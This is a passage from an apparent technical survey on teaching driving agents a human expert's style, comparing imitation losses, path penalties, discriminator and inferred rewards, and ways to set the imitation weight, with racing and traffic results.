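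Trained on the written reward alone, the agent beat the professional's best lap by 1.1 to 2.2 seconds in all four versions. This depended on the learning algorithm, since ordinary SAC with the same network design was slower than the professional in every version. An engineer who had used ordinary SAC might have blamed every difference in style on poor training.

Subosits and colleagues then added an imitation loss to the actor's objective, based on the log-likelihood of the driver's actions, with an imitation weight $\lambda$ of 10. They kept this weight fixed so that the agent would keep imitating the driver throughout training. If the weight had fallen to zero, the agent would have finished training on the written reward alone.

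They also tried a penalty for leaving the driver's usual path. At a distance $u$ along the track, let $y(u)$ be the car's sideways position, and let $\bar y_E(u)$ and $\sigma_E(u)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the driver's position there. The penalty at each step is

$$R_{\text{path}} = -\frac{\big(y(u)-\bar y_E(u)\big)^2}{\max\big(\sigma_E(u),\,\sigma_{\min}\big)^2}.$$

They multiplied this by 0.1 and added it to the written reward. Dividing by the driver's variance makes the penalty stricter where the driver is consistent than where the laps differ. The floor $\sigma_{\min}$, which they set to 1, prevents very large penalties where the laps almost coincide.

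If the floor is in metres, a car 2 metres off the average line loses 0.4 points per step where the driver's line varies by a metre or less, and 0.1 where it varies by 2 metres. The car earns 5 points per step at 50 metres per second. A professional's line probably varies by less than a metre over most of a lap, so the floor would usually apply and the penalty would mostly be a plain squared distance.

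The table gives averages over the four seeds. The lap times are also averaged over the four versions of the car, and the professional's corresponding time is 98.35 seconds.

| Training | Log-likelihood of the driver's actions | Path deviation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward only | −5.88 | 85,804 | 96.69 s |
| Imitation loss | 4.62 | 86,405 | 96.75 s |
| Imitation loss and shared laps | 4.95 | 89,732 | 96.72 s |
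| Path penalty | −1.09 | 508 | 96.42 s |
| Path penalty and imitation loss | 4.91 | 2,842 | 96.54 s |

For continuous actions, a log-likelihood is the logarithm of a density, so it can be positive. If the policy were a bell curve whose width matched its actual errors, a score of 4.62 would mean typical errors of about 0.02 in each control, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the driver's states, the agent trained with the imitation loss would therefore do almost exactly what the driver did. But its own path was still as far from the driver's as it had been without imitation.

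The path penalty cut the squared deviation from the driver's line by a factor of about 170, so the typical distance from the line shrank about 13-fold. A large improvement was expected because the agent trained on the same formula that measured the result. More surprisingly, lap times improved in all four versions, and the total reward rose slightly even though the new term can only subtract from it. Subosits and colleagues conclude that the driver's line is slightly better than the one the agent finds by itself.

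This makes the result less informative about a real conflict between speed and style, because here the driver's line was also the faster one. A small calculation shows what would happen otherwise. Suppose moving $d$ metres off the line earns an extra $b\,d$ points per step, and the path penalty has weight $w$. The agent then maximises $b\,d - w\,d^2/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$d=\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{2w}.$$

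With Toyota's weight of 0.1 and a $\sigma$ of 1 metre, the agent would drive half a metre off the line if each metre of deviation gained it 0.1 points per step. The penalty still applies after the agent exceeds the driver's return, but the agent still deviates somewhat from the line to go faster. As with any penalty in the reward, the critic also takes into account deviations that an action causes later.

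Using both signals gave high open-loop similarity but a larger path deviation than the penalty alone. The deviation also varied greatly between seeds (standard deviation 2,179). Subosits and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the agent drives faster than the professional, so the professional's steering takes it along a different path.

### Does the agent choose the same car?

Toyota wanted a stand-in driver to help engineers choose between versions of a car, but imitation did little to bring the agent's comparison of two cars closer to the professional's. The professional's best laps were almost equal in the understeering and oversteering cars, at 99.06 and 99.13 seconds. The agent trained on the written reward was 0.56 seconds faster in the oversteering car, and adding both the path penalty and the imitation loss reduced that gap only to 0.48 seconds.

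An engineer relying on either agent would choose the oversteering car, even though it gave the professional no advantage. Subosits and colleagues suggest that this car may be faster in theory but that its instability makes that speed hard for a driver to achieve consistently. The agent can follow the driver's line and still make steering corrections that the driver couldn't make reliably.

### Adding speed and variety

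Toyota's penalty measures only the car's sideways position, so the agent can still choose its speed. Subosits and colleagues designed it this way because the agent's line hardly changed between the four versions, while the professional's speed varied more noticeably over a lap when the setup changed. But a penalty that ignores speed would give little help to a driver who dislikes late braking.

Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, had already rewarded both position and speed. Four people drove eight laps each of a simulated two-lane road with 17 obstacles, and the researchers chose the steadiest driver as the expert. Their reward compared the agent's position and speed with the expert's at each point on the road, and penalised abrupt changes in steering and pedals.

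Rewarding closeness to the average lap taught the agent to drive almost the same lap every time. To capture the variation in the expert's driving, Emuna and colleagues fitted probability distributions to the recorded positions and speeds, drew 100 samples of each, and used a different sample as the target in each training episode. This reproduced the spread of the expert's driving better than using the average lap did. They used PPO because DDPG remained unstable after extensive tuning.

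The agent matched the expert's position well but drove too fast. Emuna and colleagues attribute this to missing information. The agent's sensors reached 300 metres, while the human could look across a bend and see an obstacle farther away. Two places could therefore look identical to the agent even though the human slowed down at only one of them, and a different reward can't fix that.

### Following a recorded path in traffic

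On an empty track, the expert's path remains a sensible target whatever the agent did earlier, but in traffic that depends on what other road users are doing. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to drive in city traffic with a reward based almost entirely on distance from a recorded human drive.

At time $t$, let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the agent's car and the human's recorded position, and let $\kappa_t$ be the distance the human covered in the last step. The position reward is

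$$r_t^{\text{pos}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{3}\,\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t+\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero when the human has stopped. A 3-metre error earns 0.37 if the human moved 1 metre in the last step and 0.72 if the human moved 3 metres, so the agent has more leeway at speed. A similar term for speed falls to 0.37 when the speeds differ by 4 metres per second. The full reward is 70% position and 30% speed.

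This reward also handles some choices better than a squared distance does. When the expert passes the traffic cone on either side equally often, and the two paths are 4 metres apart, a squared distance between paths favours driving into the cone, as the squared imitation loss does. If the expert covers 2 metres per step, the position reward averages 0.72 for driving down the middle and 0.76 for always passing on the left, so it favours choosing a side.

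Canevaro and colleagues trained their agent on about 270,000 recorded scenes of 15 seconds each from nuPlan, a dataset of human driving in four cities. They tested it on nuPlan's benchmark, which combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with speed limits into a score out of 100. In tests where other cars react to the agent, it scored 86.5. The same network scored 32.4 when trained by cloning alone, and 78.1 when trained with Lu and colleagues' combination of cloning and a safety reward. The best earlier imitation planner, a much larger network, scored 83.3.

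The gain over cloning comes partly from using a network that is poor at cloning, but the distance reward also improved the scores of networks adapted from three earlier planners. When the researchers added substantial noise to the agent's controls, it still scored above 82, while a planner trained only on recordings fell to nearly 40.

During training, the other road users followed their recorded paths no matter what the agent did. This is necessary because the human's path is right only for the traffic the human encountered. Suppose the human pulled out ahead of a van, and the agent reaches the junction two seconds late. With real traffic, the gap would have closed, and following the human's path would be dangerous. In a replay, the van keeps its recorded timing, so it can't brake for the agent or make room.

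Canevaro and colleagues therefore end a training episode and penalize the agent if the car collides, leaves the road or drives at more than twice the human's speed. These conditions keep the agent near situations where the recording is still valid. The penalties also act as a small hand-written reward. Without the collision condition, the score fell from 86.5 to 79.1. The agent still had trouble with narrow gaps at junctions, and sometimes braked late or ran wide in turns.

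The reward also has no term for acceleration, and in tests with replayed traffic the agent scored 87 for comfort, against 92 for one of the larger imitation planners. The reward compares the agent's position with the human's at the same moment, so driving the human's exact line a second sooner counts as a large error. This makes sense in traffic, but it would stop a racing agent from improving on the driver's lap time. Toyota's penalty avoids this problem by comparing positions at the same point on the track.

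The benchmark score doesn't measure resemblance to the expert either. Replaying the human's recorded driving in reactive traffic scored 82.0, less than the agent, partly because a recording can't respond to cars that now behave differently.

### Learning a reward from a discriminator

Both kinds of path reward need a recorded path for every road on which the agent trains. They also require someone to decide which distances matter. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. As Santana explains, training alternates between two steps:

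1. Keep the agent fixed, and train the discriminator on the expert's data and the agent's latest data.
2. Keep the discriminator fixed, and use reinforcement learning to train the agent to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

If $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert, a common reward is

$$r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

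The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 0.69 when the discriminator can't tell the agent's behavior from the expert's ($D=0.5$), and 4.6 when $D=0.99$. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) warns that this sharp growth near $D=1$ makes learning unstable, and describes a method that limits the reward there. It also covers InfoGAIL, which adds a variable that can separate styles such as cautious and aggressive driving.

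GAIL trains the agent to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls the state-action occupancy. This assumes that the agent can and should reproduce the expert's whole distribution of behaviour. If the agent is faster than the expert, the discriminator can tell them apart by speed alone and may penalise the agent, even if the expert would like to go faster. Subosits and colleagues rejected GAIL because the car's handling changed between their four versions, and because others had found it performed poorly in racing even when the handling stayed the same.

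A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), structures the discriminator so that researchers can extract a reward meant to work even when the dynamics change. AIRL can be hard to train. Canevaro and colleagues scored 58.7 with it on nuPlan's reactive test, despite adding two techniques to stabilise the discriminator. On a simpler highway task, AIRL performed almost as well as their distance reward but needed three times as many training steps.

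AIRL can also give the agent an incentive to crash. Its usual reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is about −2.2 per step when the discriminator assigns a 10% probability that the agent is the expert. A crash ends the episode and stops these penalties. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) finds that a stronger discriminator weakens the incentive to avoid collisions and stay on the road. The paper proposes shifting the reward so that its average stays near a target. Someone has to choose this target, which also determines how much staying on the road is worth.

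A discriminator may be useful even when the agent it trains performs poorly. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applied GAIL to a game in which the player moves a peg to strike a ball. The agent played poorly, but tests showed that the discriminator's output fell steadily as distance from the ball grew. It had learned that the expert stays close to the ball. The paper suggests using such tests to find terms for a written reward. They could help identify what is wrong with a corner when the expert can't describe it. In this experiment, though, the researchers already knew the answer, because the expert's own reward included distance from the ball.

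### Inferring the expert's reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is the best choice, or close to it. In principle, this reward also applies on roads where the expert has never driven. But many rewards fit the same behaviour, even a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every drive equally good.

Sensible rewards can be just as hard to tell apart. In the roundabout example, comfort penalties of $1.5a^2$ and $0.375a^3$ per second, where $a$ is the deceleration, explain equally well why the driver brakes at 2 m/s². For a full stop, however, the squared penalty produces braking at 2.8 m/s² and the cubic one at 2.5 m/s². Recording more roundabouts would not show which penalty is right, so the recordings need to include different situations.

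Huang, Braghin and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined inverse reinforcement learning with DDPG. A person in a driving simulator repeatedly drove along a straight road with a speed limit and stopped at a stop sign. The researchers assumed that the driver's reward was a weighted sum of three features: stopping at the right place, staying under the limit, and avoiding acceleration or braking above 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²).

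To find the weights, they first fitted a policy to the recordings. They then chose the weights that made the gradient of this policy's expected return as small as possible, since an expert who already drives optimally can't gain from a small change in policy. The weights were 0.55 for stopping, 0.16 for the speed limit and 0.29 for comfort. They included 30 deliberately bad drives among the 150 because perfect driving would have scored zero on every feature, making it impossible to infer the weights.

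Huang, Braghin and Wang then trained two agents on this reward. The first used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, and started from the policy they had fitted to the expert. It drove much like the expert. The second used DDPG from a random start. It reached about the same reward but drove in a completely different style, which they call "aggressive", although it stayed within the acceleration limit.

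This could happen because the comfort feature is zero for any braking below 4.9 m/s², so braking at 2 m/s² earns no more than braking at 4.5 m/s². No choice of weights could have made the reward favour the expert's gentler style. The agent that resembled the expert had the advantage of starting with that style. Inverse reinforcement learning can find weights for the features it is given, but hand-chosen features can leave out the same thing the written reward did.

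Better features can capture more. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, learned rewards for three styles from sixteen 13-second recordings of simulated driving. Their features covered speed, distance from the lane centre and position around other cars. They assumed that the probability of a drive $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward:

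$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

A drive that scores one point more is then about 2.7 times as likely, which allows for some mistakes. Levine and Koltun also required only that small changes to a drive not improve it, so a driver could take every turn perfectly on a poor route and still provide useful data.

For the aggressive driver, who cut in front of other cars, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 km/h in held-out recordings. The match was worse for the tailgater. Drives under the learned reward averaged 97.5 km/h instead of 115.3 km/h and spent no time just ahead of another car, where the human had spent seven seconds. None of the listed features measures smooth braking or steering, so good agreement on these statistics is little evidence about either.

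### Learning from comparisons

An expert can also judge drives without having to demonstrate anything. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, the researchers learned reward weights for Gran Turismo 7 from pairs of drives and labels showing which was better. The standard model gives the probability of preferring drive 1 to drive 2 as

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}},$$

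where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns under the learned reward. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is $-\log P$ of the recorded choice. The researchers compared this with a loss they call Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the alignment coefficient.

For aggressive and timid driving, experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked small groups of them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. For fast driving, a program ranked 56 solo drives by lap time, which gave 1,429 pairs. The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and tested the agents in 552 cars on the Le Mans circuit.

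The agents trained with Soft-TAC drove in clearly different styles. The aggressive agents attempted more overtakes than the timid ones, finished higher, hit more cars and left the track more often. But they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes or finish significantly higher than agents trained on the default reward. Collisions and trips off the track may have cancelled out the advantage of driving aggressively.

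The fitting method mattered for the fast style. From the same comparisons, cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 for progress and Soft-TAC produced 7.0, compared with a default of 1.0. Average lap times were 277.7 seconds with cross-entropy, 270.7 with Soft-TAC and 276.0 with the default. All three rewards encourage progress, but the other terms stayed fixed, so the weight determined how much the agent would sacrifice on those terms to make progress.

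The two losses differ mainly in how they treat comparisons that the model gets badly wrong. If the model gives the rejected drive a return 5 points higher than the preferred one, the gradient from cross-entropy is still almost at its maximum, while the gradient from Soft-TAC is close to zero. This keeps a few wrong labels from dominating, but it could also hide the comparisons an engineer with an incomplete reward most needs to know about, which are those the model can't fit because the expert cares about something that isn't among the features. It would be worth collecting those pairs and asking the expert about them before letting Soft-TAC down-weight them.

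In Gran Turismo, the researchers learned only one weight for the fast style and two for the others. They chose the features by hand, and none of the learned weights describes the line through a corner or the smoothness of the steering. A neural network that scores raw states and actions would avoid this restriction, but it has to learn much more from the same judgements. The researchers tried such a network on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with an average of about 5,700 comparisons per person. The agents earned a return of about 1,000, compared with 2,500 for agents trained on the environment's own reward.

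### When the expert's line is a mistake

A path reward teaches the agent to follow the expert's line whether or not the expert had a good reason for choosing it. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Toyota's penalty reduces the effect of isolated mistakes by averaging. If the professional runs 2 metres wide in one lap out of twelve, the average line moves by only 17 centimetres. But if the professional turns in too late on every lap out of habit, the recordings agree closely and the penalty applies at full strength. A line that works well for the baseline car may also not suit a car with less front grip.

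Comparisons can help because the driver doesn't have to be able to drive the better lap. An engineer could show the driver two recordings of the same corner, one of the driver and one of the agent trained without the path penalty, and ask which they would want from a stand-in. If the driver chooses the agent's line, the engineer can switch off the path penalty for that corner, but the penalty should stay if the driver chooses their own line even after learning that it is slower.

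## Setting how strongly imitation counts

An imitation loss and a style reward both need a weight, and the wrong weight can cancel the benefit of either. An engineer can search for a good fixed value, shrink the weight during training, or specify how closely the agent must resemble the expert and have the algorithm adjust the weight accordingly.

### Searching for a fixed weight

The usual method is to train agents with several imitation weights and keep the best one. Ju and colleagues did this for a racing agent whose style reward came from a discriminator. In the table, the offset is the car's average sideways distance from a reference line based on professional drivers' laps.

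| Style weight | Lap time | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.59 s | 0.14 m |
| 0.5 | 67.96 s | 0.13 m |
| 0.1 | 66.80 s | 0.12 m |
| 0.05 | 66.48 s | 0.16 m |
| 0.01 | 66.43 s | 0.43 m |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 made the car 1.8 seconds faster and barely changed the offset, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 gained only 0.05 seconds and more than doubled the offset. Ju and colleagues searched between 0 and 1, then needed a second search between 0 and 0.1.

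A weight that works for one reward may not work for another, as the steering example showed when the reward was multiplied by 10. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) attributes the same problem with a fixed coefficient to differences in the scale of critic gradients between tasks. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) notes that searching for the weight separately for every task is tedious and often takes too much computation.

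Too low a weight can harm performance and training stability as well as style. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned model of the world, using a cloning weight of 0.05. With a smaller weight, the policy can learn to exploit errors in that model and then perform poorly in the real environment. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) reports that learning from a single demonstration is more erratic when the weight is too small.

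### Letting the weight decay

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, introduced a well-known decaying weight in their method DAPG (demo augmented policy gradient). They trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a door and turn a pen, using 25 demonstrations per task. DAPG first clones the demonstrations, then adds an imitation term to the policy gradient with the weight

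$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^{\,k} \times \max A .$$

Here $k$ counts the updates, and $\max A$ is the largest advantage in the agent's latest data, so the weight scales with the reward. Rajeswaran and colleagues reason that, early in training, the expert's actions are at least as good as the agent's. Once the agent performs about as well as the expert, they no longer want the demonstrations to bias its gradient.

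This works well for exploration. DAPG reached a 90% success rate at moving the ball after 52 updates, while an agent with a carefully shaped reward and no demonstrations needed 880. By update 52, the decay factor had fallen to 7% of its starting value. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes DAPG as widely adopted in its field.

When the reward is incomplete, the same schedule removes the only information about the preferences the reward leaves out. Suppose the imitation weight in the steering example starts at 4 and shrinks by 5% per update, and the actor always reaches the best compromise between reward and imitation. The agent steers at 0.26 at first, at 0.43 after 50 updates and at 0.49 after 100. By then the expert's 0.2 has almost no influence, although the expert's preference hasn't changed.

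DAPG's results seem to count against this, because Rajeswaran and colleagues found its movements much more human-like than those of agents trained without demonstrations. But they judged this from videos, and the reward was only for completing the task. If a natural grasp completes the task as well as an odd one, a cloned agent has little incentive to change its grasp. A racing reward that increases with every tenth of a second saved gives the agent more incentive to change how it drives.

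Shenfeld and colleagues adjust the teacher's weight based on performance instead of a schedule. Their method, TGRL, trains one policy on the reward and a teacher's advice, and another on the reward alone. It lowers the teacher's weight if the reward-only policy gets more reward than the other policy, and raises it if the reward-only policy gets less.

In one simulated task, a robot hand had to turn a pen by touch alone, while its teacher also knew the pen's position. TGRL succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 47% for reinforcement learning and 54% for imitation. It also beat every fixed weight tested. However, TGRL defines the best policy as the one with the highest task reward. In the steering example, the reward-only policy steers at 0.5, and any influence from the expert lowers the reward, so TGRL would keep reducing the expert's weight towards zero.

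### Holding the agent to a limit

The third approach starts with a limit on how far the agent may depart from the expert. Let $D(\mu)$ be the average squared distance between the actor's and the expert's actions in the recorded states, and let $d$ be the largest acceptable value. The problem is then

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\mu(s))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\mu)\le d .$$

A *Lagrange multiplier*, a number $\lambda\ge 0$ that sets a price on exceeding the limit, turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

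$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\mu}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\mu(s))\big]-\lambda\big(D(\mu)-d\big).$$

For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ doesn't depend on the actor, so the actor maximises the same combined objective as before. The multiplier is therefore the imitation weight. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $d-D(\mu)$, and a small step downhill gives the update rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\beta\,(D(\mu)-d)\big),$$

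where $\beta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is too far from the expert and falls while it is closer than it needs to be. In the earlier code for the combined objective, this takes one more line after the actor's update:

```
lam = max(0, lam + beta * (imitation - limit))
```

In the steering example, suppose the agent's steering may differ from the expert's by at most 0.1, so $d = 0.01$. With weight $\lambda$, the difference is $0.3/(1+\lambda)$. This equals 0.1 when $\lambda=2$, and the agent then steers at 0.3. If the weight starts at zero and $\beta$ is 10, the first two updates raise it to 0.8 and 0.98, and later updates gradually raise it toward 2.

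The next table compares this limit with a fixed weight of 2 and a weight that has decayed to zero. In the last column, the agent has found that steering at 0.8 earns more, so the critic's estimate is now $-(a-0.8)^2$.

| Rule | Original reward | Reward × 10 | Critic favours 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decayed to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Limit of 0.1 | 0.30 ($\lambda=2$) | 0.30 ($\lambda=20$) | 0.30 ($\lambda=5$) |

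The imitation weight rises when the agent has more to gain by departing from the expert, as it must when the reward is incomplete. With a fixed weight, the critic can still push the agent past the edge of a per-action tolerance band. But the limit offers no protection inside it, because the weight falls to zero and the method becomes plain DDPG if the action the agent would choose without imitation is already within 0.1 of the expert's.

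*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) uses such an update with SAC in a method called COSIL. Like Wu and colleagues' steering agent, COSIL puts its imitation penalty in the reward, so it needs an expert that can respond in every state. Its expert is a policy that receives the simulator's full state.

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) presents a method that quite accurately holds a policy to a chosen limit on KL divergence from its cloned starting point. With the same limit on ten tasks, the actual divergence differed from it by 5% on average. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 50 simulated tasks, where it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 35% for a related method, QAM. These success rates don't measure style.

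Some methods adjust the cloning weight automatically without enforcing a limit on the cloning loss. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) multiplies the weight by 1.2 when the cloning loss rises above five times its recent average, and by 0.8 when it drops below a fifth of that average. If the agent drifts away from the expert slowly, the average rises with the loss, and the weight may never increase.

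The multiplier can also overshoot because it keeps rising for as long as the agent is over the limit, even if the actor is already reducing the violation. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) warns that the multiplier and the constraint can then oscillate and make learning unstable. A small $\beta$ gives the actor time to respond.

### A racing agent with a similarity constraint

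Ju and colleagues applied a constraint to race driving, using an in-house car simulator and recordings of professional drivers. They pretrained the agent with behavioral cloning, then trained it with PPO. For each training drive, they sampled a reference line from a distribution fitted to the professionals' laps and included the next five seconds of that line in the agent's state.

The agent earns reward for progress along the line, plus a weighted style reward of $\exp(-c\,\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is its distance from the nearest point on the line and $c$ is a constant. The weight rises when the average style reward is below a target. The loss printed in the paper for this weight has to be maximised, because minimising it would lower the weight when the agent strays from the line. The paper also gives incompatible values for the target.

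Mistakes in racing can take seconds to show, so Ju and colleagues trained a network to predict the car's path over the next 100 steps. They gave the agent extra reward when the predicted path made good progress and stayed close to the reference line. Learning to predict the path, even without the extra reward, cut the lap time from 66.53 to 66.32 seconds and the offset from 0.50 to 0.35 metres.

The experiments compared the full method with three baselines on three championship circuits. Two baselines gave the style reward a fixed weight; one based that reward on closeness to the line, the other on a discriminator's output. The third had no style reward, and none of the three used prediction. The figures are averages of each training run's best lap time and the offset on that lap, over 20 runs on track A and five on each of the other two.

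| Method | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and prediction | 66.23 s, 0.29 m | 66.89 s, 0.24 m | 69.69 s, 0.30 m |
| Fixed weight, closeness to line | 66.96 s, 0.45 m | 67.06 s, 0.27 m | 69.32 s, 0.73 m |
| Fixed weight, discriminator | 66.78 s, 0.13 m | 67.40 s, 0.08 m | 69.82 s, 0.15 m |
| No style reward | 67.21 s, 0.77 m | 67.46 s, 0.71 m | 69.91 s, 1.0 m |

The agent without a style reward was the slowest on every track. As with Toyota's Lexus, staying near the professionals' line seems to have helped the agent drive faster, so speed and style conflict less in these averages than one might expect.

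Track C looks more like a real conflict between speed and closeness to the line. The agent with a fixed weight for closeness was 0.37 seconds faster there than the constrained agent, but it drove 0.73 metres from the line. With the same weight on every track, its offset varied from 0.27 to 0.73 metres, while the constrained agent's stayed between 0.24 and 0.30. A constraint should keep the offset steady like this, although prediction may have contributed.

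The discriminator kept the agent closer to the line on all three tracks but made it somewhat slower. The main comparison uses a weight of 0.1, which makes this baseline look slower than it needs to be. With the weight of 0.05 from the earlier search, the lap time on track A was 66.48 seconds and the offset was 0.16 metres. That is a quarter of a second slower than the constrained agent but nearly twice as close to the line, so the better choice depends on whether the engineer cares more about speed or about staying near the line.

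A separate experiment on automatic weighting isolates its effect better, because only the weight differed:

| Style weight | Lap time | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 66.12 s | 0.38 m |
| Fixed at 1.6 | 66.23 s | 0.27 m |
| Automatic | 66.16 s | 0.26 m |

The automatic weight matched the offset of the higher fixed weight and was 0.06 seconds faster, but a difference that small could be chance. Ju and colleagues chose the two fixed weights after seeing the automatic run. The constraint's main benefit is probably avoiding a search for the weight, since a well-chosen fixed weight did about as well.

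The constraint covers only the car's path. On one lap, the professional driver twice came off the throttle before braking, while the agent stayed on it and gained time. Ju and colleagues treat the driver's lifts as mistakes that the agent corrected. They may be right, but the agent would also fail to preserve a driver's deliberate choice to lift.

### Comparing the agent with a driver's feedback

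Ju and colleagues also tested whether their agents could help choose between setups of a car. A professional had tried several setups in a simulator and described how each handled. The researchers picked three, trained an agent for each, and had every agent drive 50 laps in each of the three. They kept the best 100 of the 150 laps for each setup.

Setup 2 produced the fastest single laps, but its lap times varied the most. Setup 3 was slightly slower at its best but more consistent, and Ju and colleagues judged it the best compromise. This matched the driver's preference for stable, predictable handling over speed that was harder to control. The driver had also complained that the first car didn't turn in enough, and the agent trained on that car used more aggressive inputs.

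This is encouraging, especially since Toyota's agents did better in an oversteering car that gave their professional no advantage. But the two teams used different measures. Subosits and colleagues compared best laps, and by that measure setup 2 would have ranked first for Ju and colleagues' agents. The evidence also comes from one driver and three setups. Ju and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with agents trained without a style reward, and such agents might have produced the same ranking.

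### Putting the limit on the reward instead

*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reverses the constraint. Its method, ConsMimic, makes the agent as similar to the demonstrations as possible while keeping its return above a chosen fraction of the best return it has achieved. In the steering example, an agent that may lose at most 0.04 of the critic's estimate would also steer at 0.3. The two constraints describe the same trade-off, but one sets a limit on how much style the agent may give up and the other on how much reward.

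When a robot arm had to reach a target, the agent ignored the demonstrated path at a fraction of 1.0, kept some of its style at 0.9, and followed it fully at 0.8. With a humanoid robot, a fixed style weight of 0.5 produced good imitation on flat ground but failed on stairs and stepping stones. An agent trained with ConsMimic handled both and still moved more like the demonstrations than one trained only on the task.

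A fraction of the return is easy to explain to an engineer, but a sensible value depends on the task. Toyota's professional driver was only 1.7% slower than the agent trained on the written reward. If return is roughly proportional to average speed, a fraction of 0.9 would allow laps of 107 seconds, nine seconds slower than the driver's.

ConsMimic first trains on the task reward alone to estimate the best return, and raises that estimate whenever the agent beats it. If the agent finds a loophole in the incomplete reward, the minimum return may rise so high that only an agent using the loophole can reach it.

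### Choosing a limit and checking where it applies

Using a constraint means choosing a limit instead of a weight. Nguyen and colleagues chose their limit by grid search. Shenfeld and colleagues tried eight limits for COSIL on each of four tasks. The best limit performed about as well as TGRL on three of the four tasks, but the average over all eight limits was much worse.

A driver can at least discuss a limit in metres. The distance between the driver's own laps gives a starting point, and the driver can then compare agents trained with tighter and looser limits.

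Some limits are impossible to meet. In the traffic-cone example, the expert steers at −0.4 or 0.4 equally often, so a deterministic actor's average squared distance is at least 0.16. If the engineer sets $d$ to 0.1, the multiplier keeps rising and the actor eventually steers the car into the cone. A multiplier that never stops rising is a sign that the limit needs to change. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) warns that impossible constraints can make training unstable, and proposes a method that moves the policy towards the nearest constraints it can meet.

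A limit on the average distance can also permit large departures from the expert in a few states. Suppose the critic's preferred steering matches the expert's in nine out of ten recorded states, but in the tenth it is 0.5 and the expert's is 0.2. An agent that follows the critic everywhere has an average squared distance of $0.3^2/10 = 0.009$. This is within the limit of 0.01, so the multiplier falls to zero, and the agent ignores the expert in the one state where the critic and expert disagree. Ju and colleagues write their constraint as if it applied at every moment, but they adjust a single weight using an average, so their method has the same weakness.

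Enforcing a limit everywhere takes more than one weight. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which addresses a different problem, shows that a limit for each state-action pair needs its own multiplier, and trains a network to predict these multipliers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave state-dependent weights to future work. On a race track, an engineer could give each corner its own limit and multiplier, so that close imitation on the straights can't make up for ignoring the driver in one corner. Each multiplier would then be estimated from fewer recorded states, so the estimates would be noisier and the multiplier would need a smaller step size.

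## Testing whether the agent behaves like the expert

An agent's return can't show whether the agent has learned anything that the written reward leaves out, and benchmark scores often can't either. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to drive aggressively, neutrally or conservatively as instructed. One version's reward had fixed weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. Its benchmark driving score was about 82 whatever the instruction, and its average speed barely changed, from 7.9 metres per second under aggressive instructions to 7.8 under conservative ones. In another version, the reward weights depended on the instruction. Its scores were similar, at 79.5 under aggressive instructions and 82.7 under conservative ones, but its average speed fell from 7.7 to 6.2 metres per second. Someone who compared only the scores might have preferred the first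 version, even though it largely ignored its instructions.

### A test plan

The tests should use recordings that were not used in training. An engineer should set aside whole laps, because splitting the recorded states at random would put near-copies of the test states into the training data. If the engineer also uses these laps to choose the imitation weight, the final test should use different ones.

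Five measurements cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Action error: give the agent the expert's held-out states and measure how far its actions are from the expert's.
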